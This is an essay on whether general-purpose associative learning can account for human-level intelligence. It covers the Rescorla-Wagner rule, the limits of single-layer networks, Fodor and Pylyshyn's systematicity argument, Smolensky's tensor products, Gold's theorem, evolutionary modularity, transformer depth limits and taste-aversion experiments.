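# Can general-purpose associative learning explain human-level intelligence, and what would follow for AI?

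## What the claim says and what it is set against

Associationism is the view that one general-purpose learning mechanism, which strengthens and weakens links in response to experience, can account for human-level intelligence or comes close to doing so. On this view, language, reasoning, planning and the understanding of other people all develop from the same simple process, given enough experience. Critics hold that human minds also start with something that experience does not supply, though they disagree about what. Candidates include an inner code with its own grammar, circuits that natural selection fitted to particular problems, and a few concepts present from birth. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about this for more than three centuries. The answer now also matters for AI because it bears on how capable artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths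 of connections, can become.

An association is a learned link by which activating one mental state tends to activate another, with no further structure between them. Someone who has often heard "salt and pepper" thinks of pepper on hearing "salt", without using a rule or a reason. *Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a person who associates green with toucans but does not thereby think that toucans are green. On the associationist account, only further experience changes an association, so neither an argument nor an offer of $50,000 would stop someone connecting salt with pepper.

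Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, actions and outcomes in response to experience. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov supplied the standard demonstration. Dogs salivate at the smell of meat powder without training. Pavlov repeatedly paired the powder with a bell, and in time the dogs salivated to the bell alone. They had learned to link the bell to a response they already had. Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, studied how animals learn which actions to take. He shut cats in puzzle boxes whose doors opened when the cat lifted a lever. Cats have no instinct for levers, but a cat that escaped by chance learned to repeat the movement that had opened the door. Thorndike's Law of Effect (1911) generalises this result. It states that satisfaction after a response makes that response more likely in the same situation, and discomfort makes it less likely.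 Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns which actions to take from the rewards that follow them, descends from this law.

The idea began in philosophy. John Locke wrote briefly about the association of ideas in his *Essay* of 1690, and David Hume's *Treatise* of 1738 turned it into a theory of the mind, in which ideas derive from sensory impressions and one idea leads to another through resemblance, contiguity, and cause and effect. John Stuart Mill and Alexander Bain continued the theory in the nineteenth century, and Pavlov then studied association through laboratory experiments instead of introspection. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* (Sharp, 2024) describes how Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, in America, tried to calculate the probability of each response on each trial. They trusted that simple cases would one day add up to complex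 behaviour, which Sharp, who trained in that tradition, calls an article of faith. B. F. Skinner made reinforcement the basis of learning and rejected all talk of inner representations. By then Edward Tolman was objecting that rats form maps of their surroundings, and Noam Chomsky's 1959 attack on Skinner's account of language helped end the behaviourists' dominance.

### The error-correction rule

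In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner wrote down the version of associative learning from which most researchers still start:

ΔV = a(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link from one cue, such as the bell, to an outcome, such as food, and ΔV is the change in that strength on a single trial. λ (lambda) is the greatest strength the outcome can support, here 1 when food arrives and 0 when it does not. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, which represents how much food the animal expects. λ − ΣV is the prediction error, or what happened minus what the learner expected. The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error the learner corrects on each trial. *Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* explains that in the original theory, a was the product of the salience of the cue and that of the outcome.

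A dog that has never heard the bell expects no food when it rings, so V starts at 0. With a = 0.3 and λ = 1, the error on the first pairing is 1, and V rises to 0.30. On the second pairing the error is 0.70, which adds 0.21 and brings V to 0.51. On the third the error is 0.49, which adds about 0.15 and brings V to 0.66. Each gain is seven-tenths of the one before, so V approaches 1 without reaching it. The honeybee study treats V as the probability of a response, and on that reading the dog now salivates to the bell about two times in three. If the food then stops coming, λ drops to 0, the error becomes negative, and one trial lowers V to 0.46.

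Hull had long used a similar equation in which each cue had its own error. Rescorla and Wagner added the summation sign, which makes all the cues present share one error. If a bell and a light arrive together from the start, each gains 0.30 on the first trial. Together they now predict 0.60, so each gains only 0.12 on the second, and each ends up at 0.5. Either cue alone would have reached 1 after the same pairings. Sharp concludes that contiguity, the mere occurrence of two things together, cannot be what drives the learning. The shared error also explains blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the outcome keeps the animal from learning about a new one.

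It is disputed whether a learner with error correction still counts as associationist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Randy Gallistel think it has given up the simplicity that made associationism attractive, while defenders see error correction as a needed repair. The critics have a point about the process, since adding up expectations across cues is more than recording which things occur together. But what is learned is still an associative link, and a link with a strength of 0.66 has no more internal structure than the links Hume described.

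The modern form of the claim adds statistics to associative learning. The learner tracks frequencies and conditional probabilities (how likely one thing is, given another) across a very large amount of experience. Much of this already follows from the equation. If food follows the bell on three trials out of four, the errors average out to zero only when V is near 0.75, the conditional probability of food given the bell. Suppose food also comes on a quarter of the trials without a bell, and the room counts as a cue because it is always there. The room's link then settles around 0.25 and the bell's around 0.50, which is how much the bell raises the probability of food. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* goes further and reinterprets the rule as the animal's estimate of each link's strength, based on a prior probability for that strength and assumptions about how the strengths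 drift and how noisy the rewards are.

The same equation also connects Pavlov's dogs to artificial networks. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, adjusts the connection weights in small steps that reduce the network's error. If the error is half the square of λ − ΣV, the slope with respect to any one link is −(λ − ΣV), and a step of size a down that slope is exactly Rescorla and Wagner's ΔV. Gradient descent also trains language models, adjusting many layers of connections to improve predictions of the next word from the preceding ones. This is an example of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict one part of the data from another. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and critic of the approach, describes its most ambitious version as a radical empiricism on which patterns of conditional probabilities are enough to analyse all knowledge. Buckner (2023),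 in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, quotes this description as the extreme end of the debate.

### Three statements that can come apart

People who argue about this claim tend to accept or reject it whole. It is really a bundle of three statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

- One learning rule serves all domains.
- Little domain-specific structure is innate.
- The mind does not start with a symbol system.

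A mechanism is domain-general if it works the same way whatever the subject matter, whether faces, food, grammar or numbers. Pavlov thought conditioning was like this: "Any natural phenomenon chosen at will may be converted into a conditioned stimulus." Later work gives him some support. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications of the 1972 rule to verbal learning, social psychology, human category learning and even colour aftereffects, and *The Enigma of Number* uses it to model how children learn number words. Wide application is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because one equation can describe many separate mechanisms. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, mentions that the system for acquiring vocabulary and the one that extracts the shapes of objects may both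 perform Bayesian inference (updating probabilities in the light of evidence), but he still counts them as distinct evolved systems.

A general learning rule doesn't imply that the mind starts empty, either. Joshua Tenenbaum and other Bayesian psychologists sometimes combine domain-general learning with a good deal of innate content. The word "domain-specific" also matters here, because everyone accepts that newborns have senses, drives and reflexes. The philosopher W. V. Quine remarked that even the behaviourists were "cheerfully up to [their] neck in innate mechanisms".

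A symbol system combines discrete elements by rules that apply regardless of what the elements stand for. Those who argue that the mind uses such a system often point to systematicity, meaning that anyone who can think "Ann loves Bob" can also think "Bob loves Ann". A mind could start with a symbol system but no innate knowledge of people, objects or love, in which case experience would supply all the content but not the rules for combining it. A mind could also have dozens of innate specialised learners and no symbols.

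The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides associationism differently, into theories of learning, thinking, mental structure and implementation. A theory of learning concerns how experience changes the mind. A theory of thinking concerns whether one thought leads to the next through mere linkage, as when a cold coffee shop brings Idaho to mind, or through logical form, as when someone infers Q from P and "if P then Q". A theory of mental structure concerns the format in which the mind stores what it has learned, and a theory of implementation concerns the hardware that carries out these processes. A person can accept one of these theories without accepting the others. If a father always makes dinner when he gets home, the same experience might leave his child with an association between the two events, or with the proposition that *if* he is home, dinner will come soon, which is not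 an association.

The distinction limits what follows from the success of the neural-network models of the 1980s. Sharp proposes that these models settled the old quarrel between associationists and their cognitive opponents, because networks with adjustable connections could carry out complex cognitive tasks. That is good evidence about implementation, but it leaves open whether learning alone produces the program the network runs, and whether that program uses symbols. A network can implement a classical symbol-manipulating computer, and many who believe in mental symbols accept that the brain is an associative network running a symbolic program.

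### The rival positions

Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a *language of thought*, an inner code whose sentences have parts and a syntax. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum give the hypothesis its current form in *The Best Game in Town*, which describes six properties of such a code. It has discrete constituents, so "square" can be removed from "pink square object" without changing the rest. It keeps roles independent of what fills them, so John is the same symbol whether he loves Mary or Mary loves him. It also applies predicates to arguments, contains logical operators such as NOT and OR, supports automatic inference, and represents abstract categories, such as bottle, without any particular shape or colour. They don't require a code to have all six, but they predict that the properties cluster, so finding some should raise the odds of finding others. They look for the cluster in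 vision, infants, animals and adults' snap judgements, where ordinary language helps least. They accept that associative structures exist but reject the view that there is nothing else.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, founders of evolutionary psychology, hold that the mind consists largely of evolved modules, mental mechanisms that natural selection has each specialised for one kind of problem. Carruthers defends a version in which a module is deliberately defined loosely, as a functional component that can be isolated from the rest, somewhat like the tape deck in a hi-fi. He insists that most modules are learning systems. A desert ant, for example, learns the distance and direction of food from its nest by dead reckoning, using a mechanism that would be useless for learning English. Both sides agree that behaviour depends on learning, so for Carruthers the question is whether many learning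 mechanisms evolved separately.

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke posits much less innate structure. According to the theory of core knowledge, which she developed with Susan Carey and others, infants start with a few broad concepts and build the rest on them. Buckner lists these concepts as object, agent, social being, cause, number and space. The philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis propose a longer list of special-purpose systems, which also covers disease, kinship, predators, dominance and norms.

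Buckner's position, moderate or "origin" empiricism, lies between these views and the radical one. The psychologist Gary Marcus describes cognition as a function of four things (algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience) and defines an empiricist as someone who sets formats and innate knowledge to zero and algorithms close to zero. Buckner replies that this describes almost nobody, not even Locke or Hume, who both took memory, imagination and reflection for granted. He allows as many innate faculties as the evidence requires, provided they are domain-general. He holds that concepts must come from experience, but that the mind may transform sensory input instead of just copying it. He therefore more or less keeps the statements about innate structure and symbols, but gives up the idea that one simple rule does everything.

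| Position | What the mind starts with | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Associative learning plus statistics | One learning rule, with senses, drives and reflexes | People reliably learn or infer things that no such learner could get from the same experience |
| Language of thought | Symbols, and rules that ignore what the symbols stand for | The six properties turn up singly, or learners that start without symbols reproduce the human pattern of inference |
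| Evolved modules | Many learning mechanisms, each with its own evolutionary history | The adult brain's specialised systems turn out to be products of general learning |
| Core knowledge | A few broad concepts, such as object and number | Infants acquire these concepts only after the relevant experience, and a general learner can do so from the same experience |
| Moderate empiricism | General faculties, such as memory and imagination | General learners keep failing on human amounts of experience where learners with innate domain knowledge succeed |

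Scoring such findings is harder than the table makes it look. In a public debate in 2017, Marcus challenged Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks for vision, over an assumption LeCun had built into his networks, that a pattern has the same significance wherever it appears in an image. This is an inductive bias, which makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data. Marcus counted it as innate knowledge. Buckner replies that the assumption works for any data with the right mathematical pattern, spatial or not, and amounts to far less than the innate geometry Descartes believed in. Buckner's argument seems stronger, but it raises a problem because "object" and "number" also apply to nearly everything. He admits that one referee may call a position near the middle of the spectrum "slightly nativist" while another calls it "mostly empiricist". He proposes that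 researchers stop arguing over labels and build both kinds of agent, some with abstract knowledge programmed in and others with only general means of acquiring it, then see which do better or behave more like people.

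## What can be proved about associative learners

Buckner's plan to build both kinds of agent and compare them would be wasted effort if someone could prove that one kind must fail. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have offered such proofs since the 1960s. Some are theorems, while others rest partly on an observation about people or animals and are only as strong as that observation.

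### What one layer of connections cannot do

Suppose food follows a bell alone and a light alone, but never the two together. An animal that has worked this out responds to "one or the other but not both", which logicians call exclusive or. A learner that obeys the Rescorla-Wagner rule adds up the strengths of the cues present. Let b be the strength of the bell's link and c the strength of the light's, and let the learner respond whenever the sum exceeds a threshold θ (theta). It has to meet four conditions:

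1. No response when neither cue is present: 0 ≤ θ
2. A response to the bell alone: b > θ
3. A response to the light alone: c > θ
4. No response to both: b + c ≤ θ

Adding conditions 2 and 3 gives b + c > 2θ. By condition 1, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ and b + c > θ, which contradicts condition 4. More training can't help, because no strengths satisfy all four conditions.

One fix is to give the learner a third cue that stands for the bell and light together. If the bell and the light each have a strength of 1 and the combination has a strength of −2, the total for the pair is 0. John Pearce's 1987 theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes this approach by treating a whole configuration of stimuli as one unit that can form associations. But the number of configurations grows so fast that thirty cues have more than a billion, and an animal can't keep a unit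 for each.

A hidden layer is a set of units between the input and the output that lets a network build only the combinations it needs. Two hidden units are enough for the bell and the light. Unit A switches on when the sum of the inputs exceeds 0.5, so either cue can activate it. Unit B switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5, which requires both cues. The output unit has a link of +1 from A and −1 from B.

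| Bell | Light | Unit A (at least one) | Unit B (both) | Output (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Rescorla-Wagner rule can't train this network as it stands, because the world gives the correct value only for the output. Nothing tells unit B what it should have done. Backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made widely known in 1986, fills the gap by passing the output's error backwards through the connections. If a hidden unit has activity h and an outgoing weight v, its share of the error is

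(λ − y) × v × h(1 − h)

where y is the network's output and h(1 − h) is the slope of the unit's response, which now has to be a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a sudden switch. Each incoming link then changes by the learning rate times the cue times this share.

Suppose an untrained network receives the bell and the light together, without food, so λ is 0. A's activity is 0.8 and B's is 0.3, with outgoing weights of +1 and −1. The output is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. A's share of the error is −0.5 × 1 × 0.16, or −0.08. B's is −0.5 × −1 × 0.21, or about +0.11. With a learning rate of 0.3, A's incoming links each weaken by 0.024 and B's each strengthen by about 0.03, so B responds a little more to the pair next time. Trials with a single cue change the links in other ways, and over many rounds B can come to respond mainly to the combination. Without the hidden layer, and with a plain sum as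 the output, the procedure is the error-correction rule.

George Cybenko, and independently Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved in 1989 what is now called the universal approximation theorem. It guarantees that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network with one hidden layer stays within that margin everywhere in the range. With a single input, the reason is easy to see. One steep S-shaped unit that switches on at 2.0, minus another that switches on at 2.1, makes a narrow bump, and enough bumps of the right heights can approximate any continuous curve.

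The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, though it is often taken to mean that a network can learn anything. It puts no limit on the number of hidden units, which can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights fit a given set of examples is NP-complete even for a network of three threshold units, the size of the one in the table, once it has many inputs. No known method is therefore fast in every case, though typical cases may be much easier. The theorem also doesn't show that the examples are enough to determine the right function. The first three rows of the table, for instance, fit both "one or the other but not both" and plain "or". Nor is the ability to approximate any continuous function enough to make a system intelligent, since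 a big enough lookup table can do that too.

### Systematicity and its dilemma

The best-known argument against associative networks comes from *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), in which Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. They accepted that networks with hidden layers could detect more abstract patterns than the old single-layer networks. But they objected that a link between two units means only that activity in one causes activity in the other, so it can't mean that one is a part of the other, or its grammatical subject.

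Philosophers call the simplest version the problem of predication. Thinking that toucans are green takes more than associating green with toucans, and associationists have to explain what else it takes.

Systematicity makes this an empirical argument. Nobody meets a native speaker who can say that John loves the girl but cannot say that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book could be in that position, since any part of the book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thought is systematic in the same way as speech. If the two thoughts consist of the same parts combined by the same rules, anyone who can think one can also think the other. It's a mystery why the two abilities always occur together if each thought is an unstructured unit in a network. They expect the same of animals. An animal without systematicity could learn to choose the picture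 in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never be trained to choose the reverse. They admit that this is an empirical matter, but they are "prepared to bet" that few animals are like that.

Fodor and Pylyshyn show that labeling each unit with a role doesn't solve this problem when the network represents two statements at once. With role labels, "John loves Mary" activates *John-as-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-as-patient*. Adding "Bill hates Sally" activates three more units, but "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" activates the same six, so the network has no record of who loves whom. More specific labels, such as *agent-of-loving-Mary*, remove the confusion but require about as many labels as the language has sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have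 been seconds in the history of the universe.

Fodor and Pylyshyn don't object to a network that runs a symbolic program, and point out that a digital computer is also a network of threshold elements. But in such a network, the symbols explain the thinking. *Systematicity redux* (McLaughlin, 2009) presents this as a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture. If it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

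### Smolensky's reply

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, object that the argument assumes connectionists do without structured representations, when many had been trying to build them. The most fully worked-out attempt is Paul Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which gives a general method for storing structure in a pattern of activity. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem this method solves with the sentence "cats chase dogs".

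Suppose a network codes each word as a pair of numbers, with cats as (1, 2), chase as (1, 1) and dogs as (3, 1). If it represents a sentence by adding up the words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (5, 4), because the order in which numbers are added doesn't change their sum.

Smolensky also gives each role a code, for instance subject (1, 1, 0), verb (0, 1, 1) and object (1, 0, 1). The tensor product of a word and a role, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the word's code by every number in the role's code. Cats ⊗ subject is a grid with 1, 1, 0 in the top row and 2, 2, 0 in the bottom row. Chase ⊗ verb has 0, 1, 1 in both rows. Dogs ⊗ object has 3, 0, 3 in the top row and 1, 0, 1 in the bottom row. The code for the sentence is the sum of the three grids.

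| | "cats chase dogs" | "dogs chase cats" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the words alone | 5, 4 | 5, 4 |
| Sum of the tensor products, top row | 4, 2, 4 | 4, 4, 2 |
| Sum of the tensor products, bottom row | 3, 3, 2 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Subject read back from the grid | 1, 2 (cats) | 3, 1 (dogs) |

To read back the subject, a network multiplies each row by (½, ½, −½) and adds up the results, which is ordinary network arithmetic. For the first sentence, the top row gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 and the bottom row gives 1.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 2, which is the code for cats. The weights are chosen to give 1 for the subject's role code and 0 for the other two. Such weights exist whenever the role codes are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The grid has no slot for the subject, because each of its six numbers mixes two of the words.

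Unlike labels such as *John-as-agent*, cats-as-subject and cats-as-object share the same code for cats, so a network that can build one has what it needs to build the other. The recipe also works recursively. A whole clause can fill the role of "first clause" in a larger structure, which keeps the loving apart from the hating. But each level needs more units. With 100 numbers per word and ten per role, a single level takes 1,000 units and a second level takes 10,000. Smolensky accepts that a network of fixed size will fill up, and he shows that its accuracy then declines gradually.

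Smolensky also denies that his networks merely implement symbols. In his view, the symbolic description captures something real about the patterns, but the processing is parallel and continuous, and rules that manipulate discrete symbols only approximate it. Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product can't cause anything, because they aren't really present in the network's state the way the word "cats" is present in a sentence. This is hard to accept, since in the worked example a unit with weights of ½, ½ and −½ responds to the subject whatever the rest of the sentence is. Their better objection is that Smolensky showed only that a network *can* be systematic. A network could also lack the property, so he hasn't explained why minds always have it. But symbol systems can lack it too. A programmer can easily write a symbolic parser that accepts "John loves the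 girl" and rejects "The girl loves John". Both sides still need to explain why the mind's code is systematic.

*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found that several models had been proposed as answers to the challenge, but it was generally unclear whether they met it. Training has since become the main place to look for an answer, because a systematic code learned from experience would not need to be built in. The Encyclopedia cites a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained in 2023 to interpret new combinations of familiar elements. McCoy and colleagues report structure close to tensor products inside large language models.

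Fodor and Pylyshyn say that symbolic and connectionist architectures are both neutral between empiricism and nativism. If their systematicity argument works, it shows that adult thought has parts and a syntax, but not whether babies start with them. People who cite the argument often miss this limit.

### Gold's theorem and the need for a bias

Arguments from learnability go further and claim that no amount of experience could supply what children end up knowing. The most famous rests on a theorem E. Mark Gold published in 1967. Gold imagined a learner who hears an endless series of sentences from some language. Every sentence of the language turns up sooner or later, in any order, and nobody tells the learner that a sentence is wrong. After each sentence, the learner guesses which language it is hearing. It succeeds if it eventually guesses right and never changes its guess after that.

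Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Take the infinite language whose sentences are *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and so on. An adversary repeats *a* until the learner guesses that it is the only sentence. The learner must eventually guess this, because *a* might be the whole language. The adversary then adds *aa* and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses that there are exactly two, then adds *aaa*, and continues this way forever. The sequence covers the whole infinite language, but the learner never settles on a guess.

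Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, finds that several claims cognitive scientists have made about this result are false. The proof depends on strong assumptions, namely that an adversary can choose the order of sentences, that frequency carries no information, and that the learner must be exactly right about every language in the class. Parents don't choose their sentences adversarially, and if sentences arrive at random with stable frequencies, the absence of a construction becomes evidence against it. A construction that makes up 5 per cent of sentences has less than one chance in 28,000 of never appearing in 200 of them. A learner that predicts the next word gets this sort of evidence all the time, since each failed prediction produces an error. Mathematicians have shown that, for a very wide range of such random sources, some learner will identify the correct probabilities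 from examples alone.

Gold's theorem concerns the input and the range of possible languages, so even under his own conditions it applies as much to a learner with a full language of thought as to an associative learner. A learner needs an inductive bias, which could be an innate grammar or a general preference for the shortest description of the data. The general preference would also work for music or tracks in the snow.

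The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which Chomsky made famous, has the same gap. English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who is tall happy?" by moving the *is* of the main clause. Moving the first *is* works for simple sentences such as "The man is happy", but here it would produce "Is the man who tall is happy?" If children rarely hear the sentences that distinguish the two rules, and still choose the right one, something in them must favour it. *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection* extends this reasoning to the understanding of other minds, which children have by about four, and to notions such as *should* and *permissible*, which they grasp by three or four. Finding out how often children hear the decisive sentences requires recordings. But even if they never hear them, it follows only that children have a bias towards rules that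 operate on nested groups of words. A bias towards nested groups of anything, such as actions in a plan or parts of an object, would give the same result.

No-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, prove in the most general form that a learner needs a bias. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no cues, which allow 1,024 different situations, and a learner has seen the right response to 1,000 of them. There are nearly 17 million possible sets of right responses to the other 24. If all of these sets are equally likely, the right response to each remaining situation is as likely to be yes as no, so any method, including backpropagation, gets 12 of the 24 right on average, the same as tossing a coin.

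These theorems don't rule out a general learner, because they average performance over all conceivable worlds, almost all of which are pure noise. A learner only has to do well in this world, where similar causes tend to have similar effects and simple patterns recur. Even an innate module for recognising predators does no better than a coin toss when averaged over all conceivable worlds. The theorems show that a learner needs some bias, which hardly anybody disputes, but not whether that bias has to be specific to things like predators, grammar or faces.

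Clark and Lappin (2013) argue that the important limits on language learning are computational, because finding a grammar can take too much work even when the data contain enough information. For some classes of grammar, under standard assumptions, no efficient method exists. They add that children are subject to the same limits as any other computer, so if a class of languages is too hard for every efficient learner, children don't learn arbitrary members of it, and human languages must come from an easier class.

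### The evolutionary argument for modules

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) claim to prove that a mind with only domain-general mechanisms could not have evolved, even in principle, because it would have failed at problems that human ancestors must have solved. They give three reasons. First, what counts as an error differs from one domain to another. Second, some of the relationships that matter for reproduction show up only over many generations. Third, a truly general system would be paralysed by the number of possibilities.

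Cosmides and Tooby illustrate the point about errors with relatives. Having sex with kin is a mistake, but so is refusing to help them, so "avoid kin" is wrong as a general lesson. No single measure of success fits sex, help, trade and escaping from lions. They infer that there must be as many specialised mechanisms as there are incompatible definitions of success. This doesn't follow, because λ in the error-correction rule can stand for food, pain, warmth or company without changing the equation. Different measures of success require different innate rewards and ways of detecting when each applies, but one learning rule could serve all of them. Their remark that a woman who chose a mate by her taste in food would choose a strange one shows only that people need more than one set of preferences, which a single learning mechanism could acquire or use. Similarly, the vervet monkeys they mention,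 which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, need three responses but may not need three learning mechanisms.

The point about many generations is much stronger. Nobody can learn by trial and error, in one lifetime, how a habit affects the number of their great-grandchildren. Carruthers gives an example in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*. Evolutionary theory predicts that in species where males differ greatly in reproductive success, low-status mothers should invest more in daughters and high-status mothers more in sons. He cites American data in which low-status women whose first child was a girl breastfed her for longer and waited longer before having another baby, while high-status women showed the opposite pattern. No mother reasons her way to this from a wish for many descendants. If the data hold up, some fairly detailed desires are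 probably innate. Culture might pass on some of this knowledge, though Carruthers complains, with some justification, that people who appeal to culture seldom explain how it creates a new desire. In either case, the argument applies to goals and not to learning what a word means or where a thrown stone will land, because there the feedback arrives within seconds.

Of the arguments against general-purpose learning, combinatorial explosion sounds most like a theorem. A creature with ten possible actions at each of ten moments has ten billion possible plans, and with twenty moments it has ten billion times as many. It could not check them one by one in time to act. Carruthers argues similarly that a process that had to consult everything a person believes would never finish, so the mind must consist largely of processors that each use only a small part of those beliefs.

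Both points count against exhaustive search, but gradient descent doesn't try every possible setting of a network's weights. One backward pass gives the slope of the error for every weight and takes about as much computation as running the network. A trained network doesn't search through its stored facts either, since an input takes the same time to pass through whether the weights hold a hundred facts or a million. The drawback is that gradient descent may be slow or settle on a poor answer, and no general theorem rules that out. Carruthers also relied on the state of the technology in the early 2000s, when he judged that such networks had succeeded mostly at pattern recognition and that nearly everyone in AI assumed modularity. McCoy and colleagues can now describe networks as excelling at language, mathematics and code.

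Another argument, from engineering, is that natural selection favours specialised mechanisms because they outperform general ones. This is reasonable for problems that stay the same for thousands of generations, but weaker where conditions change faster than genes can adapt. Fiona Cowie and Jim Woodward, replying to *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*, object that modules can't evolve in isolation from one another, given how brains evolve. They also doubt that any single sense of "module" both matches what evolutionary psychologists say and makes their central claim true. *Modularity in cognition* answers this type of criticism by saying that modularity only ever meant functional specialisation. That makes the claim easier to defend, but a general learner could also develop specialised parts through training, so finding such parts in adults would no longer distinguish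 the two views.

### Fixed depth and written steps

Theorems about modern networks are narrower and more exact. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has a fixed number of layers. The layers run one after another, but each layer processes every position in the text at once. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 steps in sequence before it produces the next word, however hard the question is.

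Suppose each instruction in a list rearranges five cups in a row, and the task is to work out where every cup ends up. Following the instructions in order takes one round per instruction. Combining neighbouring instructions in pairs is quicker, because 1,024 instructions become 512, then 256, and after ten rounds only one is left. Each doubling of the list still adds a round, so if each layer does one round, a fixed number of layers will be too few for a long enough list, unless there is a faster method.

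Most complexity theorists believe that no circuit of fixed depth, built from threshold units like those in the bell-and-light network, can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. This conjecture remains unproved. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that such circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass using numbers of modest precision, so if the conjecture is true, the same limit applies to transformers. Even then, a transformer could in principle handle very long lists, since 80 rounds of pairing would cover 2⁸⁰ instructions. For lists of ordinary length, success depends on whether training finds the pairing trick.

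Writing out intermediate steps changes the result. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, it can read that order as input and apply only the next instruction, so the amount of sequential work grows with the length of the text. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve problems like the cup problem if the number of steps is proportional to the length of the input. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, transformers with small changes to the standard design can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. If it grows only with the logarithm of the length, the steps add little. As with universal approximation, these proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

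Associationists can count this in their favor, because a device that learned only to predict the next word can in principle carry out long chains of reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably say that the written notes are discrete symbols and that the network has become the processor of a symbolic machine, which puts it on the second horn of their dilemma. Both descriptions seem right, but in either case the rules for handling the notes could have come from training, so the claim about innate structure is neither strengthened nor weakened.

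### What proofs of this kind can settle

A proof can rule out a type of learner regardless of its experience, as the four conditions rule out any learner that only adds up separate cues. It can also show that something thought impossible is possible, as the tensor product does for structure in a network. Proving that associative learning falls short of human intelligence would require showing that every network of feasible size, trained on roughly the experience a child gets, fails at something children manage. Nobody has shown this, and the proof would still depend on observations of what children experience and can do. Proving that some network could do everything a person does would not settle the question either, because the network might need many lifetimes of data.

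## Conditioning experiments on animals

If one simple rule governs all learning, an animal should be able to link any cue to any outcome that regularly follows it. Pavlov believed this, and for decades psychologists assumed they could find the laws of learning by studying a rat with a lever or a pigeon with a key. In the late 1960s, experiments on laboratory rats showed that the rule could not be that simple.

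### Taste and sickness

John Garcia, an American psychologist, came to the subject by accident. He was studying low doses of radiation, which seemed to have little effect on rats except to make them drink less. They drank less only in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles instead of glass ones. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes how Garcia began to suspect that the flavour of the water was the cause. When he added saccharin to the water, the rats drank much less in the chamber.

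In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, Garcia and Koelling (1966) then compared taste with other cues. Each time a rat licked the spout, it tasted saccharin and also set off a light and a noise. The experimenters made some rats ill and gave others electric shocks to the feet. They later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the shocked rats did the opposite. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper, and that some reviewers complained it had too many treatments while others complained it had too few. He repeated the experiment with the taste and size of food pellets and got the same pattern.

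A greater sensitivity to tastes can't explain the crossover, because both groups of rats would then have learned more about the taste. The original Rescorla-Wagner theory can't produce a crossover either, because its learning rate is the salience of the cue multiplied by the salience of the outcome. Let t be the salience of the taste, s that of the light and noise, i that of illness and k that of shock. Rats made ill learn more about the taste only if t × i > s × i, which requires t > s. Shocked rats learn more about the light and noise only if s × k > t × k, which requires the opposite, s > t. The equation can fit both results only if each pairing of cue and outcome has its own learning rate.

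Rats might have acquired those rates from experience, since food causes stomach trouble more often than lights do. Domjan and his colleagues tested this with one-day-old pups. Newborn rats can't see or hear, so they used the feel of smooth cardboard instead of a light. The pups learned to avoid the cardboard after a shock and the saccharin after an illness, but not the other way round. Experience in the womb could still explain this, but an innate bias seems much more likely.

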